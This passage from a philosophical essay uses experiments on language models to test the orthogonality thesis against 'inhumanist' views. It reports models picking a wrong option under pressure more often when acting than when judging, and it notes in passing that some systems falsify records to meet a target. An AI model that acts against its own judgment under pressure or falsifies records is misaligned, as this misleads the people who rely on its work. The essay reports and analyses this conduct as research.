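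The most informative result comes from two versions of Llama 3.1 that began with the same weights but received their later training from different developers, Meta and the research institute Ai2. In Meta's version, pressure raised the probability of the wrong option by 2.8 percentage points more when the model was acting than when it was judging. In Ai2's version, the difference was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Whether a model acts on its judgment therefore depends partly on later training. A motivational externalist would expect roughly this, since something besides the judgment seems to supply the motive. A strong internalist can deny that either model makes sincere moral judgments, but the models would still behave the same way. For the likelihood version, the result is mildly encouraging, because developers can apparently produce models without a detectable gap between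 judging and acting.

Inhumanists might find more encouragement in how the models behaved when they reasoned before acting. In scenarios where it had leaned towards the wrong option, Meta's version was 35 percentage points less likely to choose that option after reasoning about what was at stake than after a task of similar length with no moral content. But Reblitz-Richardson also tested cases in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule, whereas inhumanists expect reasoning to lead an agent to question it.

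### If the models aren't sapient

An inhumanist can reply that none of this concerns rational agents. If Sambrotta is right, language models have never undertaken a commitment, so they can't have broken one. Their misconduct would then not be evidence against inhumanism, nor would the good conduct of Claude Opus 4.7 be evidence that norms guide capable systems.

This reply concedes that systems can have considerable power without being sapient, since they can evidently write software, give advice on law and medicine, and carry out long tasks with other people's files. Bostrom counts such skills as intelligence. The inhumanist might say that these abilities will stop growing unless the systems become sapient, but the 2026 defence of *Intelligence and Spirit* no longer treats sapience as the likely outcome of contemporary AI. If language models are sapient, then some sapient systems falsify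 records to meet a target, and inhumanists have to decide whether sapience requires being moved by norms. If the models aren't sapient, an inhumanist who still wants to refute the orthogonality thesis has to identify something that such a system could never learn to do.
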